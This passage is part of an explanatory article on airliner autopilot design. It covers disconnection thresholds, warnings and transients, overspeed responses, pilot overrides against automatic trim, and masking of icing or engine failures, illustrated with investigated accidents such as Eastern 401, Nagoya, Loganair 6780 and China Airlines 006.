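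Bank limits are harder to trace to a primary source. According to *A320 flight control laws*, a set of training notes rather than an Airbus document, the A320's autopilot disconnects when the bank angle exceeds 45 degrees. The flight director cues also disappear, and return when the bank angle falls below 40 degrees. Secondary sources differ on such limits, so a figure is of little use without the aircraft type and source.

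Comparable disconnection figures for Boeing types are hard to find in public documents, and the FAA's guidance leaves the angles to each manufacturer. According to that guidance, most autopilots limit the pitch and bank they will command. If the aircraft goes beyond those limits, something other than a normal autopilot command has probably moved it there, and the pilot may need to step in. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to consider an alert before any automatic disconnection that could follow.

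The FAA expects an autopilot to behave safely and predictably if a gust or a failure briefly pushes the aircraft outside its normal flight envelope. It does not require the autopilot to recover from an unusual attitude unless its makers intended it to. An autopilot not designed for this could make the situation worse. For example, if a stalled aircraft is sinking, an altitude-hold mode commands the nose up, but the pilot has to lower the nose to end the stall.

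### Choosing a threshold and a delay

A designer who wants the autopilot to disconnect at a dangerous speed has to keep ordinary gusts from triggering a disconnection. The designer can raise the speed threshold or require the speed to exceed it for a minimum period, called the persistence time. Either change reduces needless disconnections but also delays necessary ones.

Suppose gusts push an airline's aircraft past their maximum speed 1,600 times a year when nothing is wrong (all the figures in this example are invented). Half of these excursions reach 5 knots above the maximum, a quarter reach 10 knots, and so on. Of those that pass any given threshold, half stay above it for 2 seconds, a quarter for 4 seconds, and so on. In a real emergency, the aircraft gains 2 knots every second until someone acts.

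| Threshold above maximum speed | Persistence time | Needless disconnections a year | Delay in a real emergency | Excess speed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 knots | 0 seconds | 1,600 | 0 seconds | 0 knots |
| 10 knots | 0 seconds | 400 | 5 seconds | 10 knots |
| 10 knots | 4 seconds | 100 | 9 seconds | 18 knots |
| 20 knots | 0 seconds | 100 | 10 seconds | 20 knots |
| 20 knots | 4 seconds | 25 | 14 seconds | 28 knots |

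Going from the most sensitive setting to the least sensitive removes more than 98 per cent of the needless disconnections but delays detection of the emergency by 14 seconds. Two of the settings produce 100 needless disconnections a year. One has a persistence time, and the other has a higher threshold but no delay. If the aircraft is gaining 2 knots a second, the setting with the persistence time acts a second sooner. At 5 knots a second, it acts after 6 seconds, when the excess has reached 30 knots, while the other acts after 4 seconds, at 20 knots. The faster the aircraft is accelerating, the more speed it gains during a fixed delay.

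The A340 gets round this by using a smoothed Mach number, which lags behind the real one. A short gust barely moves the smoothed value, but a large excess moves it quickly. Suppose it closes 18 per cent of the remaining gap every second (Airbus does not give the real rate). If a gust takes an aircraft from MMO to 0.04 above it, the smoothed value passes the threshold of 0.03 above MMO after about seven seconds. If the excess is 0.06, that takes about three and a half seconds. A gust of 0.04 that dies away after five seconds does not disconnect the autopilot.

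The smoothing would have mattered for the A340 crew who wrongly switched off two healthy air data units after an overspeed warning. According to Airbus, the aircraft was at 38,000 feet when its tailwind dropped by 41 knots in 14 seconds. Airspeed rises when a tailwind drops because momentum keeps the aircraft moving over the ground at nearly the same speed. The overspeed warning sounded for nine seconds. The captain disconnected the autopilot during the actual event, but simulations showed that the smoothed Mach number would have stayed below the threshold and the autopilot would have remained engaged.

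An A321 approaching Paris on 20 July 2012 shows the danger of a disconnect threshold that is reached late. The BEA reports that the captain wanted to descend faster and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which disconnected the autothrust without the co-pilot noticing. The autopilot then levelled off at 4,000 feet with the engines still at idle, and raised the nose to hold that altitude as the speed fell. Both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft the controller had mentioned.

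The autopilot disconnected because of the high angle of attack, about 30 seconds after the speed fell below the selected value. The speed was then 177 knots, 26 knots below the lowest speed the crew could have selected. No alert had sounded before the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft had a low-energy warning, but it worked only below 2,000 feet with the flaps extended far enough. The flight director stayed on and commanded a nose-up pitch because the aircraft was sinking below 4,000 feet, even though the pilot needed to lower the nose to regain speed. The captain added thrust, and the aircraft recovered after losing 160 feet.

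A threshold so close to the edge of the envelope rarely causes a needless disconnection, but the pilot has little speed to spare when the aircraft reaches it. An earlier alert that leaves the autopilot engaged could give the pilot more margin, if it does not sound so often that crews begin to ignore it.

### The warning and the jolt

Section 25.1329 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers these systems on large transport aircraft. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires a warning to each pilot after any autopilot disconnection. The warning must be visible, audible, timely, and distinct from all other cockpit warnings. Autothrust disconnection requires only a caution.

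Under the FAA's guidance, the sound should also continue until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing the disconnect button again or re-engaging the autopilot. The A340 was certified in 1995 under older European standards that lacked this provision, and its warning lasted at most 1.5 seconds when a pilot pressed the disconnect button.

According to the BEA, an Air France A340 cruising at 35,000 feet on 22 July 2011 met turbulence and exceeded its maximum Mach number. Three seconds after the overspeed warning began, the co-pilot pressed the autopilot disconnect button and pulled the sidestick back. He later did not remember moving the sidestick. The cavalry charge, which warns that the autopilot has disconnected, never sounded because the overspeed chime had priority and did not pause until the disconnection warning's 1.5 seconds had passed.

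The captain took 99 seconds to realise that the autopilot had disconnected. By then the aircraft had climbed to 38,150 feet and begun to descend. The crew had also missed the "AP OFF" message, the disappearance of the "AP1" label and a climb rate that reached 5,700 feet per minute. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator consider requiring the newer kind of warning, which the A380 and Boeing 787 already had, on all aeroplanes heavier than 5.7 tonnes.

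The rule also limits how far a disconnection may disturb the aircraft. It defines a transient as a disturbance in the controls or flight path that cannot be explained by the crew's inputs or the environment. A minor transient may cause a little extra work or some discomfort in the cabin, but it does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can deal with it easily. A significant transient may reduce safety margins significantly and even cause non-fatal injuries, but the crew must be able to recover without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

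The rule allows a disconnection to cause only a minor transient in normal conditions, but a significant one in severe weather or after a failure. Those are also the conditions most likely to cause an automatic disconnection. An autopilot holding a large control force against ice or a fuel imbalance cannot disconnect without some effect, and the FAA separately asks for an alert before the most hazardous cases.

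Canada's regulator objected to the mention of injuries when the FAA proposed these definitions. It argued that people could interpret the wording too differently, and that certification specialists should decide whether a transient was acceptable. The FAA kept the wording because it matched the categories already used for system failures, which made decisions depend less on the individual specialist.

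The limits on transients concern how the aircraft moves. When an autopilot disconnects because its airspeed readings disagree, there may be no transient, but the pilot may still face a harder task than after a sharp roll with all the instruments working.

### Three responses to an unsafe speed

Section 25.1329 also requires a means of keeping the aircraft from going too far outside its normal speed range while the guidance system is in use. If the aircraft does leave that range, something must prevent the system from guiding it to an unsafe speed. The FAA assumes that pilots cannot be relied on to prevent these speed deviations just by watching the airspeed. Some existing systems stay engaged until the aircraft slows to a stall or accelerates well beyond VMO or MMO.

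The FAA accepts three responses once the system has detected the problem and alerted the crew. Each has a cost:

| Response after the alert | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the speed | Works even if the pilots are slow to act | The aircraft may leave its assigned altitude or path |
| Disconnect | The pilot gets a distinct warning and full control | The pilot takes over near the edge of the envelope |
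| Stay engaged in the same mode | The aircraft keeps to its path | The speed may get worse until the pilots act |

A manufacturer can combine these, or leave the protection to another system, such as the flight-control computers. If the manufacturer relies on an alert alone, it should show that the alert will come early enough for pilots to keep the speed within an acceptable margin.

The best response to excessive speed depends on the phase of flight. In level cruise, an autopilot could slow the aircraft by climbing, but it might climb towards another aircraft. The FAA therefore prefers it to hold altitude while the excess is small, and gives 6 knots as an example. Autothrust should meanwhile reduce power. If the excess grows larger, the autopilot may climb to reduce the speed. In a climb or descent, it should use pitch to control the speed if reducing thrust is impossible or not enough.

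On an approach, an aircraft with too little thrust cannot hold both its speed and its descent path. The autopilot may follow the path until the speed falls to a protection value, and then sound an alert. It can then leave the path to preserve speed, stay on the path, or disconnect. The FAA has accepted an alert and a change to speed protection at about 1.13 times the reference stalling speed, which is about 124 knots for a stalling speed of 110 knots.

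These provisions date from a revision in 2006. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) records that the old section 25.1329 dealt only with the autopilot. Another section covered the flight director's switch, and neither covered autothrust. The FAA brought all three functions into one section and added requirements on speed protection, disconnection transients, confusing mode changes and pilots overriding an engaged autopilot. It was responding to accidents and incidents, a 1996 report by its own human factors team, and recommendations from US accident investigators. One recommendation called for an audible warning whenever pitch or bank went beyond what the autopilot could command.

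The FAA's draft rule said that the guidance system itself must not steer the aircraft to an unsafe speed. During consultation, Dassault Aviation, a French aircraft manufacturer, pointed out that this would rule out designs that only alert the pilots, which the FAA had said it would accept. The final rule instead requires "a means" of preventing unsafe guidance, and the FAA explained that this can be a pilot who acts on an alert. An autopilot can therefore comply without disconnecting or correcting the speed, as long as the pilots are alerted.

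The revision took effect in May 2006 and aligned US and European standards. The FAA judged that the revision's benefits would justify its costs if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years. It applied only to new designs and some major design changes, so many aircraft already in service kept autopilots built to the older rules.

### Overspeed in cruise

Exceeding the maximum speed is fairly common. Airbus studied data from more than a million flights for *Management of Overspeed Events in Cruise* and found about one exceedance in every 1,400 flights. At that rate, an airline operating 1,000 flights a day would have about 260 a year. Most happen in cruise, when the wind changes.

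Airbus found that crews disconnected the autopilot in 25 per cent of the flights with an exceedance, which it advises against. Crews had not selected a lower speed in 30 per cent of these flights, and had not used the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that add drag, in 60 per cent.

Airbus gives several reasons for leaving the autopilot on during an overspeed. The maximum operating speed (VMO) and Mach number (MMO) are well below the speeds to which it designs and tests its aircraft, so pilots have time to respond. The autopilot keeps the aircraft on its path while the autothrust reduces the engines to idle. The crew can then extend the speedbrakes, which slow the aircraft without disturbing its path. Airbus requires an inspection only after larger overspeeds, such as 20 knots above VMO, and says these inspections have found no problems on its fly-by-wire aircraft.

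If the speed exceeds the limit by a large margin or for a prolonged period, the flight-control computers activate high-speed protection, which raises the nose to slow the aircraft, and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot can then adjust the pitch gently, leave the speedbrakes out until the speed is back within limits, and re-engage the autopilot after returning to the planned path. According to Airbus, taking over earlier has little benefit and risks a large, abrupt control movement.

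The flight-data study does not prove that last point, because crews who disconnected may have met stronger gusts than those who did not. Airbus also received several reports of abrupt control movements during a manual takeover causing a large altitude deviation, but it does not say what share of takeovers ended this way. Simulations of individual flights are better evidence because they repeat the same gust with the autopilot on. The Air France A340 that climbed more than 3,000 feet in 2011 gained only about 200 feet in a simulation Airbus ran for the BEA. Airbus also found that the autopilot would have kept the A340 that lost its tailwind on its path, whereas the aircraft climbed to 39,900 feet after the captain took over.

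In another event, an A319 pilot pulled back sharply when the aircraft reached VMO in a descent, producing 2.33 times normal gravity. Three of the four cabin crew were thrown to the floor, and one suffered a serious ankle injury. STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 524* (2017), from Switzerland's accident investigators, observes that pilots usually understand a "limit" as an absolute maximum, so their first reflex may be to avoid passing it. Crews were also not required to memorize the overspeed procedures, although there is little time to read a checklist when the speed is rising. Europe's regulator later concluded that the existing techniques were adequate, and pointed to new training advice from Airbus.

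Crews also need to know roughly when the autopilot will disconnect. *A346, en route, Clariden Switzerland, 2018* describes an A340-600 overspeed much like the tailwind case, and possibly the same flight. None of the pilots knew the speed at which high-speed protection would disconnect the autopilot, or that the system used a smoothed Mach number. A pilot who sees the speed pass MMO and expects the autopilot to disconnect soon has some reason to take over first.

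The advice to leave the autopilot on is for brief overspeeds on Airbus aircraft, and does not apply to every unsafe speed. On the A321 near Paris, the autopilot itself was raising the nose as the speed fell, and waiting made the situation worse. Other manufacturers' systems also behave differently when a pilot intervenes. In March 2017, a Boeing 737-800's speed was rising towards VMO near Canberra when the pilots' response disconnected the autopilot more abruptly than they expected, and two cabin crew suffered significant injuries. According to *B738, en-route, west of Canberra Australia, 2017*, the pilots' response was customary at the airline but appeared in neither its procedures nor Boeing's, and the designers of a modification to the autopilot had not taken it into account.

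## When pilot and autopilot disagree about who is flying

Pilots sometimes push or pull on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged, so both are trying to move the same elevator. The FAA calls this an override, meaning an action to prevent, oppose or change what the autopilot is doing without disconnecting it first. A pilot may override deliberately, for example to climb at once after a collision warning. Pilots also do it by mistake, because they think the autopilot is already off.

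The FAA chose not to ban override outright, because it might be a crew's last resort after a failure. Since 2006, US rules for new designs have required that an autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. Manufacturers can meet that requirement in more than one way.

### How hard a pilot has to push

Some autopilots disconnect when the force on the controls passes a set threshold. With others, the pilot can overpower the servo, but the autopilot stays engaged and keeps correcting towards its own target.

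For autopilots designed to disconnect when the pilot overrides them, FAA guidance gives a disconnect force of 25 pounds at the control column or wheel, which has proved suitable on some aircraft types outside the approach. On some types, the FAA has accepted higher forces for approach, landing and go-around (the climb away from an abandoned landing) to reduce needless disconnections. Sidesticks may need different forces.

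The force needed to disconnect the autopilot must be high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while getting into the seat doesn't disconnect it, but low enough that a pilot who needs control immediately can take it easily. If the threshold is too high, a pilot can also push steadily for a long time without reaching it while the autopilot works against the push. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to show that a sustained push below the threshold is safe too. Fly-by-wire Airbus aircraft avoid the problem because a push too light to disconnect the autopilot has no effect on the flight path.

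Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) compared 22 airliner types for the AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016). It looked at what happens when a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot, and when a pilot presses the pitch trim switches on the control wheel. These are some of the results:

| Aircraft | Force on the column or stick | Pitch trim switches |
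|---|---|---|
| Fly-by-wire Airbus types | Disconnects the autopilot | Not needed in normal flight |
| Boeing 777 and 787 | Disconnects the autopilot | No effect |
| Boeing 737NG built before 2015 | Usually changes the autopilot's mode | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Boeing 747, 757 and 767, with one autopilot engaged | Autopilot stays engaged but cannot trim against the pilot | Disconnect the autopilot |
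| Saab 340 | Autopilot stays engaged; a caution appears | Disconnect the autopilot |
| Saab 2000 | Autopilot stays engaged and can trim against the pilot; a caution appears | No effect |

On older 737NGs, a firm push on the controls switches the autopilot to control wheel steering, a mode in which the pilot steers through the autopilot by moving the wheel. Boeing's service records indicated that crews might not notice or understand the change, so from January 2015 it built new 737NGs with autopilots that disconnect instead.

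### Eastern 401: a push that nobody noticed

An unnoticed mode change had contributed to a fatal accident more than forty years earlier. On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down did not come on. The crew abandoned the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and set the autopilot to hold that altitude while they worked on the light.

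The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the autopilot had probably stopped holding altitude because someone pushed lightly on a control column, perhaps when the captain turned to speak to the flight engineer. On this aircraft, one of the autopilot's two pitch computers released altitude hold at about 15 pounds of force and the other at about 20. The autopilot stayed engaged but held the aircraft's pitch attitude instead. Because the two thresholds differed, the captain's panel could show altitude hold as off while the first officer's still showed it as on.

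The aircraft descended gradually over the Everglades at night. A brief chime sounded when it was 250 feet below the selected altitude, but nobody in the cockpit reacted. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet on radar and asked how things were coming along, without mentioning the altitude. The first officer noticed the altitude discrepancy only seconds before the crash, which killed 101 of the 176 people on board. The nose wheel had been down, but the bulbs in its indicator had burnt out.

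The NTSB's main finding was that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. They were all dealing with the light and relied on the autopilot to keep the aircraft level. A higher force threshold might have prevented the mode change, but because nobody was monitoring the instruments, the crew would still have been vulnerable to a slow descent from any other cause.

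### How automatic trim works against the pilot

An override is more dangerous when the autopilot also controls the trim. As described earlier, automatic trim removes any steady force that the autopilot's servo is holding. Suppose the autopilot is holding 2,000 feet and a pilot who thinks it is off pulls back to climb:

1. The aircraft rises above 2,000 feet, so the autopilot commands the nose down and its servo pushes against the pilot's pull.
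2. The servo is now holding a steady force. The trim system responds as it would to a tail-heavy aircraft, by trimming nose-down.
3. The nose begins to drop, and the pilot pulls harder to keep it up.
4. The aircraft is still above 2,000 feet, so the servo keeps pushing and the trim keeps moving.

The next table illustrates this with simplified numbers. The forces and the limit on the column roughly match a Saab 2000 at high speed, but the trim rate of a tenth of a degree per second is invented. The pilot has to pull with 25 pounds of force to overpower the servo, plus about 10 pounds for each degree of nose-down trim, because each degree has to be cancelled with a degree of nose-up elevator.

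| Time | Nose-down trim | Nose-up elevator from the column | Pull on the column | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0° | 0° | 25 lb | Balanced |
| 20 seconds | 2° | 2° | 45 lb | Balanced |
| 40 seconds | 4° | 4° | 65 lb | Balanced |
| 60 seconds | 6° | 6° | 85 lb | Balanced |
| 80 seconds | 8° | 6.4°, column fully back | 89 lb | 1.6° nose-down |

If the pilot lets go at 40 seconds, nothing cancels the 4 degrees of nose-down trim and the nose drops sharply. If the autopilot disconnects instead, its 25 pounds of resistance vanish while the pilot is still pulling with 65, so the column jerks back and the nose rises. Even after easing off, the pilot has to pull with 40 pounds to keep the nose level until someone removes the trim.

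On many airliners, trimming moves the whole horizontal tail. In its rulemaking notice, the FAA compares the tail and elevator to a jackknife when they oppose each other. Light aircraft can have the same problem. According to the ATSB's *Autopilot advice, limitations cautions and warnings (written and audible)*, Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna aircraft, added a warning to the safety supplement for its propeller aircraft that the trim will oppose a pilot who overrides an engaged autopilot.

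### China Airlines 140: pushing down against a climb

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus 300B4-622R*, he accidentally triggered the go-around mode while descending through 1,000 feet. The thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the glideslope.

The co-pilot reduced the thrust and pushed the column forward to get back to the glideslope. According to the AAIB, the captain asked him to disengage the go-around mode, but he did not. He then engaged the autopilot, which came on in go-around mode and commanded a climb while he was trying to descend.

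For about 30 seconds he kept pushing, and the autopilot trimmed the tail further and further nose-up. He tried to trim nose-down with the switches on his control wheel, but they did not work while the autopilot was engaged. The A300 had no alert for this kind of mistrim.

Disconnecting the autopilot did not remove the trim, and by then the angle of attack was high. The stall protection automatically applied full thrust, which pitched the nose up more. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft kept climbing. When he increased thrust again to go around, the nose rose further. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

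FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that Japan's investigators criticised both the design of the flight-control computers and the crew's actions and training. Airbus had already recommended, but not required, a modification to the computers. China Airlines had judged it not urgent and planned to install it when the computers next needed repair.

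Four months after the accident, the NTSB (1994) recommended that the FAA require changes to the A300 and A310 autopilots so that they would disconnect when a pilot applied a set force to the controls or the trim, at any altitude and in any mode. The FAA then issued a series of directives, which by 1998 required disconnection above a set column force. *NPA No 18-2006* (2006), a proposal by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, traces the FAA's 1996 human factors study, and through it the revised autopilot rules for later aircraft, to the Nagoya accident.

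### Loganair 6780: fighting an autopilot they thought was off

On 15 December 2014, the crew of a Loganair Saab 2000 broke off an approach to Sumburgh, in Shetland, because of a storm near the airport. The autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when lightning struck the aircraft. The captain expected a strike to cut off the generators, which would disconnect the autopilot. He had practised that scenario in simulator training for the Saab 340. He had flown 4,640 hours on that type and 143 on the Saab 2000.

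After lightning struck the aircraft, one of the pilots began to pull the control column back. The strike had caused only minor damage, but the autopilot was still engaged. The aircraft climbed in steps towards 4,000 feet while the autopilot trimmed nose-down to return it to 2,000 feet. Both pilots pulled on their columns and pressed their trim switches, but the switches had no effect. By 4,000 feet they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force, and the column was almost fully back.

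At high speed, the Saab 2000's trim can move the elevator further than the control column can. At 270 knots, pulling the column fully back gives 6.4 degrees of nose-up elevator, but full nose-down trim gives 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The trim had reached almost 9 degrees when it stopped, and the aircraft began to dive.

The autopilot disconnected 2 minutes and 46 seconds after the lightning strike, because one of the air data computers had briefly sent invalid data. Without that fault, it would have stayed engaged until the nose was 17 degrees down, its pitch limit. The trim switches now worked, and the crew began to pull out. The aircraft reached 330 knots, 80 above its maximum operating speed. As it passed 1,600 feet it was descending at 9,500 feet per minute, a rate that would have put it in the sea in ten seconds. It levelled off at about 1,100 feet, and nobody was hurt.

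Both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnection warning when the lightning struck, although the autopilot was still engaged then. They may have been recalling the warning that sounded when the autopilot did disconnect, almost three minutes later. The captain did not remember the cautions that the aircraft was out of trim. A letter P had flashed on the main flight displays, followed after about ten seconds by a message, a chime and an amber light. The captain did not know what the P meant, and the aircraft's manual did not explain that it could mean a pilot was overriding the autopilot. The displays also showed "AP" in green when the autopilot was on and in white when it was off.

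The crew's other attempts to regain control addressed faults that the aircraft did not have. They selected an emergency trim system, which stayed inactive because the computers had detected no failure. The captain also separated the two control columns, in case one had jammed.

Saab argued that the autopilot was there to assist a crew who monitored it properly, and that letting the trim switches disconnect it would cause more accidental disconnections. Saab also suggested that disconnecting the autopilot might have made things worse, given how disoriented the crew were. Sweden's accident investigators, the SHK, stressed that the aircraft had behaved as designed and that the crew had misjudged what the autopilot was doing.

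The AAIB calculated that an autopilot with a 25-pound threshold would have disconnected about 20 seconds after the strike, at 2,200 feet, and concluded that this would have prevented the loss of control. Saab's suggestion is hard to test, but the recorded data fit the AAIB's conclusion better. The aircraft responded normally to its controls throughout, and the crew recovered it after the autopilot disconnected, even though it was in a steep dive with the trim almost fully nose-down.

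### On when it is off, off when it is on

The crew of Eastern 401 thought the autopilot was holding their altitude when it had stopped doing so. The crew of Loganair 6780 made the opposite mistake and thought the autopilot was off when it was on. At Nagoya, the co-pilot had engaged the autopilot himself, but he kept pushing against it instead of disconnecting it or cancelling its mode.

Pilots cannot reliably tell from the feel of the controls whether the autopilot is flying. In January 2016, a BAe ATP cargo turboprop was approaching Guernsey at night when the co-pilot pressed the disconnect switch and heard no alert. The controls felt extremely stiff, and both pilots believed the autopilot was still engaged (AAIB, 2016). According to AeroInside's *West Atlantic ATP at Guernsey on Jan 26th 2016, control problems*, the flight data indicate that it had disconnected at 220 feet, at about the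 time the co-pilot first pressed the switch. Nose-up trim probably made the column heavy. Tests found no autopilot fault, though investigators could not entirely exclude an intermittent one. Unlike the Guernsey crew, who took the stiff controls to mean that the autopilot was on, the Loganair captain may have attributed them to damage from the lightning.

The required disconnection warning helps a pilot who thinks the autopilot is on when it is off, but only if it sounds when it should and the crew hear it. At Guernsey, the absence of a warning helped convince the pilots that the autopilot was still on. The warning also does not cover a change like the one on Eastern 401, where the autopilot stayed engaged but stopped holding altitude. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider an extra alert where missing a mode change would be dangerous, but mode changes are routine, and an alert for each one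 would soon distract the crew.

When a pilot thinks the autopilot is off but it is on, disconnection by force is the more direct remedy. Pulling hard enough on the controls turns the autopilot off, even if the pilot hasn't recognised the mistake. The AAIB knew of no serious incidents caused by autopilots that disconnect this way. However, the less force this takes, the more easily an accidental push can disconnect the autopilot and leave nobody flying the aircraft.

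It also helps if the trim switches disconnect the autopilot, since pilots naturally try to trim away a heavy force. By July 2006, at least ten reports had described crews overpowering the autopilot on the Fokker 70 and 100. In one, near Paris in 2000, both pilots were holding the column almost fully forward without realising that the autopilot was on, and the captain had passengers move to the front of the cabin to help bring the nose down. Dutch regulators required a change that disconnects the autopilot if a pilot operates the trim switches for more than 1.5 seconds. Fokker had received no further reports by April 2015.

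But pilots under stress do not always think to trim. On a Boeing 737 near Bournemouth in 2007, the pilots did not use the trim switches until 50 seconds after they first pushed the column fully forward to stop the nose rising. The autopilot was not opposing them, but the delay shows why the AAIB prefers autopilots to disconnect when pilots apply force to the controls.

Alerts alone are weaker still, because crews usually override an autopilot when something else has gone wrong, and they can miss a warning while dealing with it. The AAIB cites a simulator study by Dehais and colleagues (2013), who gave 28 pilots a landing-gear warning. Half the pilots also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and 57 per cent of them missed the warning sound. All the pilots without windshear noticed it.

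Regulators have acted on some of this evidence. The AAIB's *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO*, which records their replies up to July 2024, shows that Europe's regulator at first thought that making the Saab 2000's autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies force to the controls was too extensive a change. However, the regulator issued a directive on the aircraft in 2018. In 2022, Britain's regulator required the BAe 146's autopilot to disconnect when a pilot uses the trim switches.

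Under European guidance since December 2020, the automatic trim in new designs should not oppose the crew in a way that causes unacceptable motion. Manufacturers may still reduce the risk with an alert and a crew procedure instead of automatic disconnection, if the alert is early and noticeable enough. The AAIB judged this "Not Adequate" because an autopilot like the Saab 2000's could still be approved. The FAA drafted matching wording on trim and said that disconnection by force might not be feasible when manufacturers modify older aircraft.

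Loganair also changed its procedures. Whenever the autopilot disconnects, even automatically, the pilot flying now presses the disconnect button and announces the disconnection, and the other pilot confirms it on the display. Its Saab 2000 pilots also practise overriding an engaged autopilot in the simulator every three years. These measures cost little, but the new procedure has pilots press the button only when they believe the autopilot has just disconnected. After a lightning strike like the one in 2014, pressing it would turn off an autopilot that was still engaged, if the pilot remembered to do so before pulling on the column.

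## How an autopilot can hide a growing problem until it disconnects

An autopilot can spend minutes compensating for ice, uneven engine power or an uneven fuel load without the pilots feeling anything. This is called masking because it hides the problem from the crew.

An autopilot usually hides a growing problem in the same way. Something starts to roll the aircraft to one side, perhaps thicker ice on one wing, a loss of power in one engine, or uneven fuel in the wing tanks. The autopilot detects that the bank is slightly off target and applies opposite control. The flight path looks normal, but the control wheel moves further and further off centre. Eventually the autopilot reaches the limit of its control authority and the aircraft begins to roll anyway. When the autopilot then disconnects, or a pilot disconnects it, the opposite control disappears within seconds and the whole imbalance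 acts on the aircraft at once.

Designers limit how far an autopilot can move the controls so that a faulty one cannot roll the aircraft steeply before a pilot reacts. Pilots can move the controls much further, so an autopilot can reach its limit while the aircraft still has plenty of control movement left.

In pitch, automatic trim takes over most of the load from the servo and stays in position after the autopilot disconnects. Many autopilots have no automatic trim in roll, so the servo holds the entire correction and releases it when the autopilot disconnects.

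The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement of February 2001, describes how this happens in icing. At low speed, ice gradually makes the controls less effective, and the crew cannot feel the change while the autopilot is flying. When the autopilot runs out of control authority and disconnects, the pilot suddenly has an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and aerodynamically much worse than before. Until the policy statement, the FAA had accepted that crews might detect trouble from cues such as a change in attitude or engine noise, but accidents had shown that these cues were not reliable enough.

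### A worked example in roll

The figures in this example are invented. Ice is building up on the left wing, and every ten seconds the autopilot needs another 4 degrees of right wheel to keep the wings level. It can turn the wheel at most 20 degrees. For each degree the autopilot falls short, the aircraft rolls left at 1 degree per second. The autopilot disconnects at 45 degrees of bank, and the wheel springs back to centre.

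| Time | Right wheel needed | Right wheel applied | Roll rate to the left | Left bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0° | 0° | 0° per second | 0° |
| 25 seconds | 10° | 10° | 0° per second | 0° |
| 50 seconds | 20° | 20°, the limit | 0° per second | 0° |
| 60 seconds | 24° | 20° | 4° per second | 20° |
| 65 seconds, before disconnection | 26° | 20° | 6° per second | 45° |
| 65 seconds, after disconnection | 26° | 0° | 26° per second | 45° |
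| 67 seconds | 27° | 0° | 27° per second | 98° |

For the first 50 seconds, the attitude display shows level wings. The crew then have 15 seconds in which the bank is visible and growing. When the autopilot disconnects, the ice hardly changes, but the aircraft rolls more than four times as fast and passes 90 degrees of bank in less than two seconds. A pilot who took hold of the wheel immediately would need 26 degrees of right wheel to stop the roll, and more to level the wings.

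### China Airlines 006: an engine failure without rudder

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco, with 274 people on board. The outer engine on the right wing lost power, which made the aircraft yaw and roll to the right. Pilots normally counter this with the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) explains that this autopilot could not move the rudder. It controlled roll only with the ailerons (near the wingtips) and the spoilers (panels on top of the wing that reduce lift), and it could turn the control wheel no more than about 23 degrees.

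The flight recorder captured the whole sequence:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then back to centre | 64° right |

The aircraft also slowed from 251 knots to 221. The force an aileron produces is proportional to the square of the airspeed, so the same wheel angle lost more than a fifth of its effect. Meanwhile, the other three engines kept producing high thrust.

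The captain was worried about the speed, so he used the autopilot's pitch control to lower the nose. When the speed kept falling, he disconnected the autopilot so he could lower the nose faster. The first officer remembered seeing a "slight" bank to the right just before this, but the recorded wheel movement suggests the bank was about 64 degrees when the captain disconnected the autopilot.

In the next 33 seconds, the aircraft fell more than 10,000 feet, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and rolled through a full circle. It had entered cloud, and the pilots thought their attitude displays had failed. The NTSB found that the displays had probably been working and that the crew were disoriented. The captain began to regain control when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet, about two minutes and twenty seconds after disconnecting the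 autopilot. The pull-out reached about five times normal gravity and broke large pieces off the horizontal tail, and two people were seriously hurt.

Boeing's training manual already had a procedure for an engine failure with the autopilot on. The pilot should add thrust, trim the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnect the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. That way, the rudder takes over the load before the autopilot disconnects. The captain used no rudder before he lost control.

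The autopilot's masking of the problem explains only part of this accident. It hid the effect of the engine failure for a little over a minute, but the aircraft then rolled steadily to the right for about 50 seconds while the attitude displays showed the roll. The captain was following the attempt to restart the engine, which was bound to be difficult at 41,000 feet because the maximum altitude for a restart was 30,000 feet. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

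### Comair 3272: a thin layer of ice

On 9 January 1997, a Comair Embraer 120, a twin-engine turboprop, was approaching Detroit at 4,000 feet in icing conditions. Its flaps were up, and it was slowing towards the 150 knots the controller had assigned. The NTSB's 1998 accident report describes a thin, rough layer of ice on the wings that the crew may not have been able to see or recognise as dangerous.

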